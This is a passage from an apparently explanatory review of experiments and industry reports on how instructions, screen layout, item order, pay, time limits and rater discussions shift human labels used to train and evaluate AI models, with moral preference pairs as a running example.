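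However, both projects recheck only the answers that differ from the model's. If a rater and the model make the same mistake, nobody checks it, so the corrections can increase agreement with the model even if each one is reasonable. The effect was small in *MM-SCALE*, where removing all the reconfirmed items barely changed how well the tested models' rankings matched people's. A project with more disagreements could limit this effect by also reviewing a random sample of the items where the rater and the model agreed, without telling the reviewer which items those were.

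## Experiments on instructions, examples and screen layout

Raters who see no colleagues' votes or model suggestions still see the developer's question, definitions, examples and screen layout. These are usually the same for every rater on a project, so, like a model suggestion, they can push everyone's answers in the same direction.

### Examples that come back in the data

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading instructions that contained a few sample questions. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the samples and looked for it in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of a dataset's samples and 60.5% of the workers' questions. In a dataset about the duration of events,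 all three samples and 88% of the workers' questions used "how long".

Some of that overlap would have occurred anyway, since "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. To check, the researchers ran a small test in which ten graduate students wrote questions from instructions with and without samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the students had seen samples and in 38% when they hadn't. In a second task, the pattern "what is the name" appeared in 32% of questions when they had seen samples and in 8% when they hadn't.

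The copying also affects model scores. A model trained only on questions with the common pattern averaged 55.9 on test questions that shared the pattern and 42.2 on those that didn't. If most test questions share the pattern, the overall score overstates the model's ability.

These workers wrote questions rather than labels, so the result doesn't show that samples change labels. It applies more directly to projects in which raters write the prompts for a chatbot. If every sample prompt about ethics concerns lying, the moral preference pairs may be mostly about lying.

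### One screen or two

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues kept the definitions the same and changed only the arrangement of the screens. They randomly assigned each of 917 people from Prolific to one of five designs. Under each design, three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language.

| Design | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
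| Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

A developer who replaced the single screen with the fourth design would get a quarter more hate speech labels on the same tweets. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because people who had ticked one box didn't consider the other. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is also the most common, since it needs the fewest clicks. Raters chose the hate speech label somewhat more often when that question came first. The gap was wider in a 2022 study that Kern and colleagues cite, with 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and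 39.3% when it came second.

The researchers then trained a language model on each design's labels and tested all five models on a mixture of labels from every design. Accuracy, averaged over tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. The model trained on single-screen labels did worst on offensive language. However, models did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from the others, so the designs probably affected the models less than one might conclude from the table. Also, no two groups used the same design, so it is hard to say how much the models would have differed just because different people supplied the labels.

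### The previous item

A rater's last answer can also influence the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing datasets by fitting the equation

$$\text{label}_t=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{label}_{t-1}+\beta_2\,\text{expert}_t+\text{noise}$$

where $\text{label}_t$ is a worker's answer to item $t$ and $\text{expert}_t$ is a trusted answer to the same item. (For two-option tasks they used the logistic version.) If workers judge each item on its own merits, $\beta_1$ is zero.

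In two datasets with two possible answers, workers were less likely to choose an answer they had just given. Excluding workers who gave the same answer throughout, the odds were about 17% lower when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, and about 40% lower when they judged which of two events happened first. Workers may have expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black, or one item may have made the next look different by contrast.

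The third dataset showed the opposite effect, anchoring. Workers scored machine translations on a 100-point scale, and their scores drifted towards the score they had just given. Translations that followed a poor one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a good one. Among competent workers the effect weakened over a set of 100 items, perhaps because they were still settling on a scale at the start.

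Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order. The previous item still influences each worker, but that item varies between workers, so the errors tend to cancel out. This is an easy fix for moral labels too, although none of these datasets contained any. A mild insult might seem harmless after a string of slurs, or it might seem worse because of them. The developer can use separate orders without knowing which effect occurs.

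### Rewording the question

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested whether small changes in instructions affect people the way they affect language models. People on Prolific rated how offensive texts were or named the emotion in them. Each task had a basic wording and nine variations, and ten people answered each item under each wording.

Five of the nine variations significantly changed the spread of offensiveness ratings: reversing the order of the options, changing their intensity, changing their number, adding definitions and asking for a confidence score. Three others changed the emotion labels people chose: replacing the options with synonyms, misspelling them and telling people to be careful. Capital letters in the options made no significant difference in either task.

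The evidence for most of these effects is weak. With 18 tests, about one would be significant by chance. The tests also treated all the answers as independent, although each person labelled about 20 items, so a few unusual people could have produced a significant result. Only two variations passed the strictest threshold that Li and colleagues reported ($p<0.001$), and both changed the answer options, one by changing their number and the other by using synonyms. A new set of options can change what people record even if their opinions stay the same. Combining ratings of "harmful" with ratings of "inappropriate" is therefore riskier than combining ratings from slightly reworded questions.

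### What raters know about the writer

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) changed what raters knew about who wrote a tweet. They had found that raters in widely used datasets tended to label tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, as offensive. A model trained on one dataset flagged 46% of the tweets in this dialect that raters hadn't called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

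Mechanical Turk workers then judged 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, or instructions to consider the writer's likely race. For tweets in African American English, these shares answered "yes":

| Question | Tweet only | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

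Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of how much others would be offended, but only the instructions about race significantly lowered their ratings of how offended they were themselves. People's beliefs about others seem to have been easier to shift than their own reactions, as in Deutchman's experiments on norms.

The workers may have understood the tweets better. A word that is an insult from an outsider can be a friendly greeting within a community, and a rater who doesn't know who is speaking has to guess. Prejudice may affect that guess. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 paper, cites later work by Sap and others in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic. But the extra instructions also hinted at what the researchers cared about. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem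 prejudiced could have influenced the answers, and three quarters of the workers who took part were white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that such prompts can reinforce raters' biases instead of suppressing them.

### When changing the label is the point

A developer could reply that instructions are supposed to change how people label. For example, a social media company that bans certain insults wants its moderators to apply the ban even if they disagree with it. So whether a shift in labels is an error depends on what the labels are for.

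Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two purposes of labelling. Descriptive labelling records raters' own views, as a survey does. Prescriptive labelling applies one view, set out in the developer's guidelines. The researchers consider both legitimate but argue that a developer should choose one. Otherwise the dataset neither shows what people believe nor applies any rule consistently.

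To illustrate the difference, they divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20, all of whom labelled the same 200 tweets.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

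Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, corrects for chance agreement, but it works for more than two raters. The short definition did not improve agreement. People who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as people giving their personal views, so they were probably giving their personal views too. Developers who give raters a one-paragraph definition may be wrong to assume that the raters apply it.

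*HateDay* (2024) used the prescriptive approach on a much larger scale, with 36 raters who were told to follow extensive guidelines strictly. The three raters who labelled each tweet all agreed on 93.4% of tweets. This is weaker evidence that the guidelines produced agreement than it seems, because the tweets were a random sample of ordinary traffic, most of which is easy to recognise as harmless.

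In prescriptive labelling, disagreement between raters means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should find out which. In descriptive labelling, it may come from a real difference of opinion or a careless mistake, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone. Röttger and colleagues also point out that a descriptive project may need dozens or hundreds of raters per item to represent a population.

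The distinction sorts the influences covered so far as follows:

| What moved the label | Descriptive | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed rule | Error | Intended |
| Examples in the instructions | Error | Intended, unless raters copy an irrelevant feature |
| Screen design or item order | Error | Error |
| The writer's dialect | Acceptable if real readers would know it | Intended if the rule depends on it |
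| Other raters' votes or a model suggestion | Error | Error if it leads raters away from the rule |

So the developer's reply is a good defence of guidelines, but not of the effects that Kern and Mathur found, because the number of screens shouldn't affect whether a tweet is labelled as hate speech. A developer using a prescriptive approach can at least compare the labels from each screen design with careful expert labels and keep the design that matches them better. There is no such check under a descriptive approach, so the best option may be to vary the design and report how much the answers change.

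### The grandmother question under both approaches

Suppose 20 raters compare the two responses about the grandmother with dementia. Response A supports the white lie and Response B advises against it.

For a descriptive label, the developer asks, "Which response do you personally think is better?" Suppose twelve raters choose A and eight choose B. The result is the 60% to 40% split. If the raters had seen a tally that favoured B and the split had become 8 to 12, the data would misreport what at least four people thought on their own, even if B is the wiser advice.

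For a prescriptive label, the developer asks, "Which response better meets the guideline?" and supplies a rule to mark down any response that recommends deception. Now 19 raters choose B. The remaining rater's vote for A is an error, even if the reasons for it are humane. If that rater switched to B after seeing a tally in its favour, the label would become more accurate, even though the rater had only followed the crowd.

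Those 19 raters might all believe that the lie is kinder. Their agreement is evidence that the rule is clear, not that people disapprove of lying to someone with dementia. Anyone who later reads the dataset as a record of human preferences would mistake the raters' compliance with the rule for their opinion. Which of the two labels a developer needs depends on what the preference data is for.

Few developers would want such a blunt rule. If they add an exception for cases in which the truth would cause needless distress, each rater must decide whether the grandmother's distress would be needless, and the vote may split 11 to 9 again. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Prescriptive moral labels will therefore often contain some personal opinion, and the dataset does not show which labels do.

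### Finding the hard cases before writing the rule

Developers often discover such gaps only after raters have begun to disagree. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, tested a way of finding them earlier, in three stages:

1. Workers read a draft instruction, search the web for cases that it doesn't settle and give each case a short name.
2. The developer picks some of these cases and decides how to label them.
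3. Other workers label the data, using instructions that now include those decisions.

The researchers used questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" Workers found ambiguities that the researchers had missed. One submitted a picture of a Chihuahua under the name "toy dog", which turned out to be a term for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

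Anchoring also affected the first stage. The researchers had to include one ambiguous example to explain the task, and in early trials some workers just looked for similar ambiguities. Showing workers what others had already found seemed to help. Of their submissions, 93% were valid, compared with 60% from people who worked alone. But each group made only 15 submissions, and the number of useful new ambiguities differed by just one, five against four.

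For the third stage, the researchers created six tasks by giving each of three questions two possible meanings. Nine workers labelled each image. The middle column below shows the task in which the developer wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs.

| Added to the instructions | Accuracy, wolves count as dogs | Average accuracy, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 72% |
| Random examples | 66% | 78% |
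| Pictures of ambiguous cases | 90% | 86% |
| Names of ambiguous cases | 91% | 89% |
| Pictures and names | 87% | 89% |

Random examples helped on average, but examples chosen for their ambiguity helped more. Workers could also apply a decision to cases they hadn't seen. After learning that robot dogs didn't count, nearly all of them correctly excluded stuffed toys, compared with only 22% given random examples.

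Adding more raters would not have achieved the same thing. In two of the six tasks, workers with random examples were right on only about 42% of the ambiguous images, and the majority vote of nine workers was wrong because they shared a natural reading of the question that differed from the developer's.

A much larger experiment on medical images also found that the kind of instruction matters more than its length. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images. A longer written description worked no better than a minimal one. Adding example pictures cut the odds of a severe error, such as missing the instrument, to 0.37 times the odds with the minimal text. Detailed guidelines did help in Röttger's experiment, where raters had to decide what should count as hateful, but the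 difficulty in this one was mostly recognising an object in a poor image.

The three stages would suit a prescriptive moral project, though neither experiment involved moral labelling. Given a draft rule against recommending deception, raters might raise surprise parties, bluffing in poker, a novelist who needs dialogue for a con artist, and the grandmother. The developer would have to rule on each before labelling began. As in Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy would mean agreement with what the developer wanted. Raters could point out that the rule forbids a kind lie to a confused widow, but the developer would still decide whether it should.

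## Experiments on time limits and pay

Raters with the same instructions and screen may work at different speeds and for different pay. The experiments on pay used tasks with known answers. The experiments on time limits, some of which used moral dilemmas, have conflicting results on whether a deadline changes people's judgements and in which direction.

### What extra pay changes

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, published in 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led workers to do more work but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. But paying by quota produced better work for less money than paying an equivalent piece rate.

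If higher pay leads each worker to label more items, fewer people may label a dataset of a given size. That could narrow the range of opinion in a set of moral labels.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that money can improve quality too. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Everyone was offered 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some got the dollar regardless, and the rest got no bonus. Either kind of bonus led workers to find about 1.3 more mistakes. The conditional bonus was cheaper because many workers missed the target, bringing total pay to 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

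According to Ho and colleagues, the unconditional dollar improved the work because workers feared rejection and had more to lose when the pay was higher. They had promised half of the workers that finding one mistake would be enough to get paid. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk is therefore partly performance pay, even when the client never mentions a standard. Mason and Watts may have seen no such effect because their instructions had already given workers an idea of what was expected.

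A five-cent bonus made little or no difference. A one-dollar bonus also helped workers spot differences between pictures, but it didn't help them transcribe accented speech, and it had at most a slight effect on transcribing handwriting. Workers who spent longer on the spelling and picture tasks did better, while time made no significant difference to the transcriptions. The speech transcribers got only about 75% of words right, so they had room to improve, but trying harder didn't help them make out the words.

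Moral rating probably involves both kinds of work. Extra effort helps a rater who has to check a long chatbot answer for dangerous advice, but it may not help one who has read both answers to the grandmother question and is torn between them. A developer who wants to pay a bonus for good moral labels has to decide which labels are good. A bonus based on gold items rewards agreement with the developer, and the obvious alternative is to reward agreement with other raters.

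### Pay for matching other raters

Suppose a rater earns a 10-cent bonus for giving the same answer as another rater chosen at random. This rater prefers Response B, which advises against lying to the grandmother, but expects 60% of the others to choose Response A.

| The rater's answer | Bonus if the other chose A | Bonus if the other chose B | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the expected majority view) | 10¢ | 0¢ | 6¢ |
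| B (the rater's own view) | 0¢ | 10¢ | 4¢ |

This rater loses a third of the expected bonus by answering sincerely. A bonus for siding with the majority of a group of five would be no better, since the rater would win it 82% of the time by answering A and 52% by answering B. If everyone who prefers B reasons this way, all the raters will answer A, which is the bad equilibrium Della Penna and Reid described.

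Raters on fixed wages can have a similar incentive. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reports that Microsoft pays raters of Bing search results by the hour, but also audits them by comparing their scores with those of their peers and specialist auditors. If raters think they could lose their jobs over a poor audit, they have a reason to give the answer they expect their peers and the auditors to give.

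### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Economists and psychologists have proposed payment rules that reward sincere answers even when nobody can check them. The rules rely on the fact that people's opinions affect how they expect others to answer. For example, people who prefer A might expect 70% of other raters to choose A, while people who prefer B might expect only 60% to do so.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. The developer treats each rater's answer as a forecast of another rater's answer and pays for the forecast's accuracy. For example, the forecast chance that the other rater chooses A might be 70% if the first rater answers A and 60% if the first rater answers B. One suitable payment, in cents, is $10(1-e^2)$, where $e$ is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is 1 if the other rater chose A and 0 if not.

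| Answer | Pay if the other chose A | Pay if the other chose B | Expected by someone who prefers A | Expected by someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1¢ | 5.1¢ | 7.9¢ | 7.5¢ |
| B | 8.4¢ | 6.4¢ | 7.8¢ | 7.6¢ |

Both kinds of rater now earn more by answering honestly, but only by a tenth of a cent. The developer could widen the gap by scaling up the payments, but would still have to know the 70% and 60% figures in advance. A worse problem is that if everyone else always answers A, a rater earns 9.1 cents for A and 8.4 cents for B. Unanimous agreement on A is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays everyone more than honesty does.

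Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know those figures. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will choose each option. An answer then earns the score

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of raters who chose it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

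Suppose 12 of 20 raters choose A and eight choose B. Those who choose A predict that 30% of raters will choose B, and those who choose B predict 40%, so the average prediction is about 34%. The actual share is 40%, so B scores ln(0.40/0.337), or 0.17. A scores −0.09 because it is less popular than predicted. B therefore has the higher score, even though fewer raters chose it.

A's supporters would have no reason to switch beforehand. They expect 70% to choose A, and they know that B's supporters will predict less, so they expect A to beat the average prediction. B's supporters expect the same of B, so each side expects its sincere answer to score best. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough raters and they share the same background assumptions. Few raters would work through the mathematics, so most would have to take the developer's word that honest answers score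 best.

Showing raters earlier votes would undermine both methods. If raters see a large tally, supporters of A and B will make much the same prediction about the next rater. Because their opinions no longer lead to different predictions, the methods no longer reward them for answering sincerely.

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen tested the truth serum and 13 other social, financial and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk workers. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers each raised the average by almost half an answer. Purely social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

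The penalty shows that paying for agreement can improve factual work. If most workers are roughly right, a worker who tries to match them has a reason to look for the right answer. The experiment measured correct answers, and a scheme that rewards conformity did about as well as the truth serum, so it doesn't show that the truth serum makes people more sincere. Both schemes may have worked simply by making people think harder. To test sincerity on moral questions, a developer could collect private answers under fixed pay, then assign raters to different payment rules and see whose answers move towards the majority.

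### Deadlines on factual labels

Limiting the time for each item can improve labels as well as save money. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked workers on the platform CrowdFlower whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared the combined labels with experts' judgements. The labels were best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document. American workers with no time limit reached a kappa of 0.50 with one set of experts, while those who saw each document for exactly 30 seconds reached 0.61. Limits of three and seven seconds generally made the labels worse.

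In the most successful version, however, workers couldn't move on before the time was up. When they could, limits of 15 and 30 seconds hardly changed agreement with the same experts, so the benefit may have come partly from keeping people from rushing. The best time is also uncertain, because the American workers' kappa was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25 and 0.61 at 30. *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) found no significant difference in quality between limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds, although tighter limits could make people work faster.

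Raters may also speed up without a deadline. Thomas and colleagues found that Bing's raters spent about 0.16 seconds less on each successive label in a session, while their scores drifted towards "good". The researchers suspect fatigue, since these raters were paid by the hour and had little reason to hurry.

### Moral judgements made in a hurry

According to an influential theory, people react to sacrificial dilemmas in two stages. They first feel a quick emotional aversion to harming anyone, which they may then override by reasoning more slowly about how many lives the harm would save. If so, rushed people should give more deontological answers.

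Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found this pattern for some dilemmas. They gave 33 students at most eight seconds to answer after reading each dilemma, and made 34 others wait three minutes. In dilemmas where someone had to use force on one person as a means of saving others, 52% of the rushed answers were "no", compared with 31% of the slow ones. Other kinds of dilemma showed no significant difference. In a second experiment, the researchers told 80 students either to answer quickly or to deliberate, but let them choose their own pace. The figures were almost the same, at 50% and 32%.

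Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and half had to wait at least 35 seconds. These shares gave the consequentialist answer:

| Dilemma | Answered within 35 seconds | Waited at least 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a trolley to another track | 66% | 59% |
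| Push a stranger off a footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Divert poisonous fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Throw an injured person off a lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference in the averages was not significant. But the time limit significantly increased consequentialist answers to the switch and footbridge dilemmas, the opposite of what the theory predicts. It reduced consequentialist answers to the lifeboat dilemma, though this effect was significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and country.

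Chance is a more likely explanation for the conflict than Tinghög's looser deadline, since Suter and Hertwig's main result rests on three dilemmas and fewer than 150 students. The deadline probably doesn't explain the conflict because the total times were similar. Tinghög's 35 seconds included reading time, while Suter and Hertwig's students took about 27 seconds to read a dilemma before their eight seconds began.

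Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to give the first answer that came to mind and then answer again after thinking it over. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of the two-stage theory, report the results of an experiment that used this method. In about 74% of the pairs of answers, both were consequentialist, and only 11% changed from deontological to consequentialist. Most of the final consequentialist answers therefore matched the first answer. People may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, so the method could understate how much deliberation changes people's answers.

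In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Cummins and Cummins (2012) found that shorter deadlines reduced consequentialist answers. But they noted that people might say "no" to hard questions when short of time, so those answers may not express a moral principle. If raters do this too, a deadline would make them call fewer posts harmful when asked "Is this harmful?" and fewer posts acceptable when asked "Is this acceptable?"

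These experiments do not show a consistent direction in which time pressure moves moral judgements. Tinghög's study is good evidence against a large average effect across its four dilemmas, but a ten-point difference on the footbridge dilemma could still change many individual labels. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average while still changing the labels on particular items.

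A developer also can't assume that slower answers are better. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, argues that deliberate reasoning isn't correct by definition. Deliberation may not even make people more likely to choose the option that saves more lives. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. More time still gives raters a chance to read the whole item, which is reason enough to allow it.

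### Pressure combined with other people's answers

None of the experiments described here varied time or pay while also showing participants answers from peers or a model on moral items. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, came closest. They asked 119 Japanese students, all women, whether to pull the lever in the trolley dilemma. With a five-second limit, 52.9% gave the consequentialist answer. That share fell to 43.7% when the students answered again without a time limit, and to 37.0% after about five minutes of discussion in small groups. The students also became less willing to take responsibility for the one person's death, which may explain the change better than a new respect for moral rules.

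Every student went through the three stages in the same order, and no group discussed the dilemma under a deadline. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of time, repetition and discussion, or show whether hurried people conform more.

On factual tasks, rewards for accuracy have had different effects when combined with other influences. In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus for accuracy didn't help people catch an AI's mistakes. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, which greatly increased conformity. The results may differ because Deutsch and Gerard rewarded whole groups, so a person who disagreed could lose the prize for everyone.

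A developer could test how time limits change the influence of earlier votes by randomly assigning raters to four groups, each with a short or long limit and with the votes shown or hidden. If seeing the votes shifted labels by 5 points under the long limit and 15 under the short one, the shorter limit would have tripled the votes' influence. A short limit could also reduce their influence, because a rater with eight seconds may not look at the votes.

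## What developers and raters disclose about working pipelines

Experiments show that votes, suggestions, instructions and deadlines can change labels, but not how often raters encounter these influences on real projects. That information comes from developers who describe their own methods and from raters who talk to journalists, unions and researchers. Neither group has measured how much these influences changed the labels.

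### InstructGPT's raters in 2022

OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training a language model on people's rankings of its responses. The paper on the project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the raters in some detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened candidates with a test, looking for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output.

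*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the screening included measuring raters' agreement with the researchers, who had first labelled a small amount of data themselves. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) quotes the researchers explaining that they did this for sensitive content. Such items work like gold items on a matter of opinion.

The researchers also wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, where an answer to one rater could become a rule for the whole team. For example, if someone had asked whether a chatbot may recommend telling a white lie to a person with dementia, one reply could have settled the question for all 40 raters.

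Some instructions changed between training and testing. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training data, but in the final evaluation it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Raters could therefore prefer a response in training and reject it in testing without changing their minds about it. OpenAI also stopped asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the response. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group.

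The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. An unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently didn't produce an unusually uniform team, unless the unscreened group had easier prompts.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model trained on some raters' choices could predict those of others. It was right 69.6% of the time for new raters and 72.4% for the raters it was trained on. The small gap suggests that the raters had similar preferences. But they all worked for the same researchers under the same instructions, which could also have narrowed the gap.

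OpenAI had trouble with one form of dependence, among preference pairs drawn from the same ranking. Each rater ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled these pairs together as if they were independent observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which corrects for the repeated use of one person's ranking but not for any influence that raters had on one another.

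### A guideline for raters who use chatbots

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent project that used language models at almost every step. The company Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and tried to find the reliable ones. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, checked pairs over about nine months. They spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

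Their guideline allowed raters to consult search engines and chatbots, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For factual claims they had to use a search engine, and for code they had a language model run the program. The guideline strictly forbade leaving the whole decision to a model and made the rater responsible for the final judgement. Nobody can tell from the label alone whether a rater followed this rule, because someone who weighs a chatbot's opinion may submit the same answer as someone who copies it.

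Raters also received unrequested help from a language model. Before they judged a pair, the model classified it by topic, objectivity and controversy, listed the qualities that a good response should have, and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Raters could edit all of this. In a check of 500 pairs, people rated the model's guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

A guideline written for a single pair can work like a suggested label. For the grandmother pair, a model might write that a good response "avoids deception" or that it "spares her distress", and either phrase would nearly decide the rater's choice. For objective pairs, the team often went further and had a model mark each response correct or incorrect in advance. This saved time, but the model's verdict came before the rater's own, as it did for the New York raters who accepted most of GPT-4's themes.

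The researchers later had some of the pairs labelled again in four ways and compared the results with the original human labels.

| Who labelled the pairs again | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| Models guided by people, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

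Liu and colleagues conclude that models guided by people do better than models or people alone. This is plausible for objective pairs, since a model with search tools can check facts that a rater doesn't know. But the raters who made the original labels could also use language models, so some of the agreement may reflect the models' influence on both sets of labels. The examples in the last row also came from the original raters' work. On subjective pairs, agreement with the original labels is weak evidence that a label is better.

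The team discarded a pair if the rater couldn't tell which response was better, and gave priority to pairs that a model had classed as objective and uncontroversial. It had a practical reason to avoid conflicting preferences, because in early trials, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as formatting. The researchers describe this finding as under-studied.

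The surviving human labels then influenced many other pairs. Language models labelled more pairs after being shown up to eight similar ones that people had judged, and reward models helped select and correct millions of others. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human checking, while the final training set contained 26 million. If the checkers shared a habit, such as preferring cautious advice, it could spread to many pairs that none of them had read.

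### How often papers explain disagreements

Skywork AI's paper describes one company's method and can't represent the rest of the industry. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more broadly what researchers report. It covers 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate long texts written by models.

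Only around 30% of the papers explained how the researchers resolved disagreements between raters. Among those that did, majority vote was the most common method (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and some process for reaching consensus (17%). About one paper in twenty therefore described a consensus process, and most of the others don't make clear whether raters talked to one another before giving their final answers.

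Some papers had nothing to explain, for example because only one person judged each text. The figures are otherwise generous, since Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however brief. About half of the papers included the guidelines that raters followed, and 29% reported what raters earned. The exact percentages are uncertain because the people who classified the papers sometimes disagreed. On yes-or-no questions, they matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

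The raters in these papers were testing models, so the papers are not evidence of how companies collect preference pairs for training. They do show that even published research often omits the information needed to judge whether labels were independent.

### Consensus meetings among Google's raters

In September 2025 the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's investigation into the people who rate Google's AI products. Casilli (2025), a sociologist quoted in the article, reproduces it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi.

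One of them, who was still employed there and asked for anonymity, described work like the grandmother example. She saw a prompt and two responses, chose the one that better fitted the guidelines and recorded any violations. Some prompts were about moral questions, such as when corruption is good.

After she submitted a rating, other raters judged the same case. If the ratings didn't match, the raters held a "consensus meeting" to clarify the difference. In her account, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

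This resembles the paired discussions that Ho and Yin found helpful, but their workers could still disagree after the chat, while the GlobalLogic meetings were held to align ratings.

She is the only source for her claim about bullying, and she gave no figure for how often raters changed their answers. Casilli, commenting as an outside expert, thought people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation would probably sway such a group. If GlobalLogic kept the ratings from before and after each meeting, it could count how many changed and check whether the same people usually prevailed.

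GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google did not dispute the account of the meetings in its statement. If the statement is accurate, a rater who gave in would have distorted a test of the model, not its training data. Test results can still affect which version a company releases or what its engineers try to fix.

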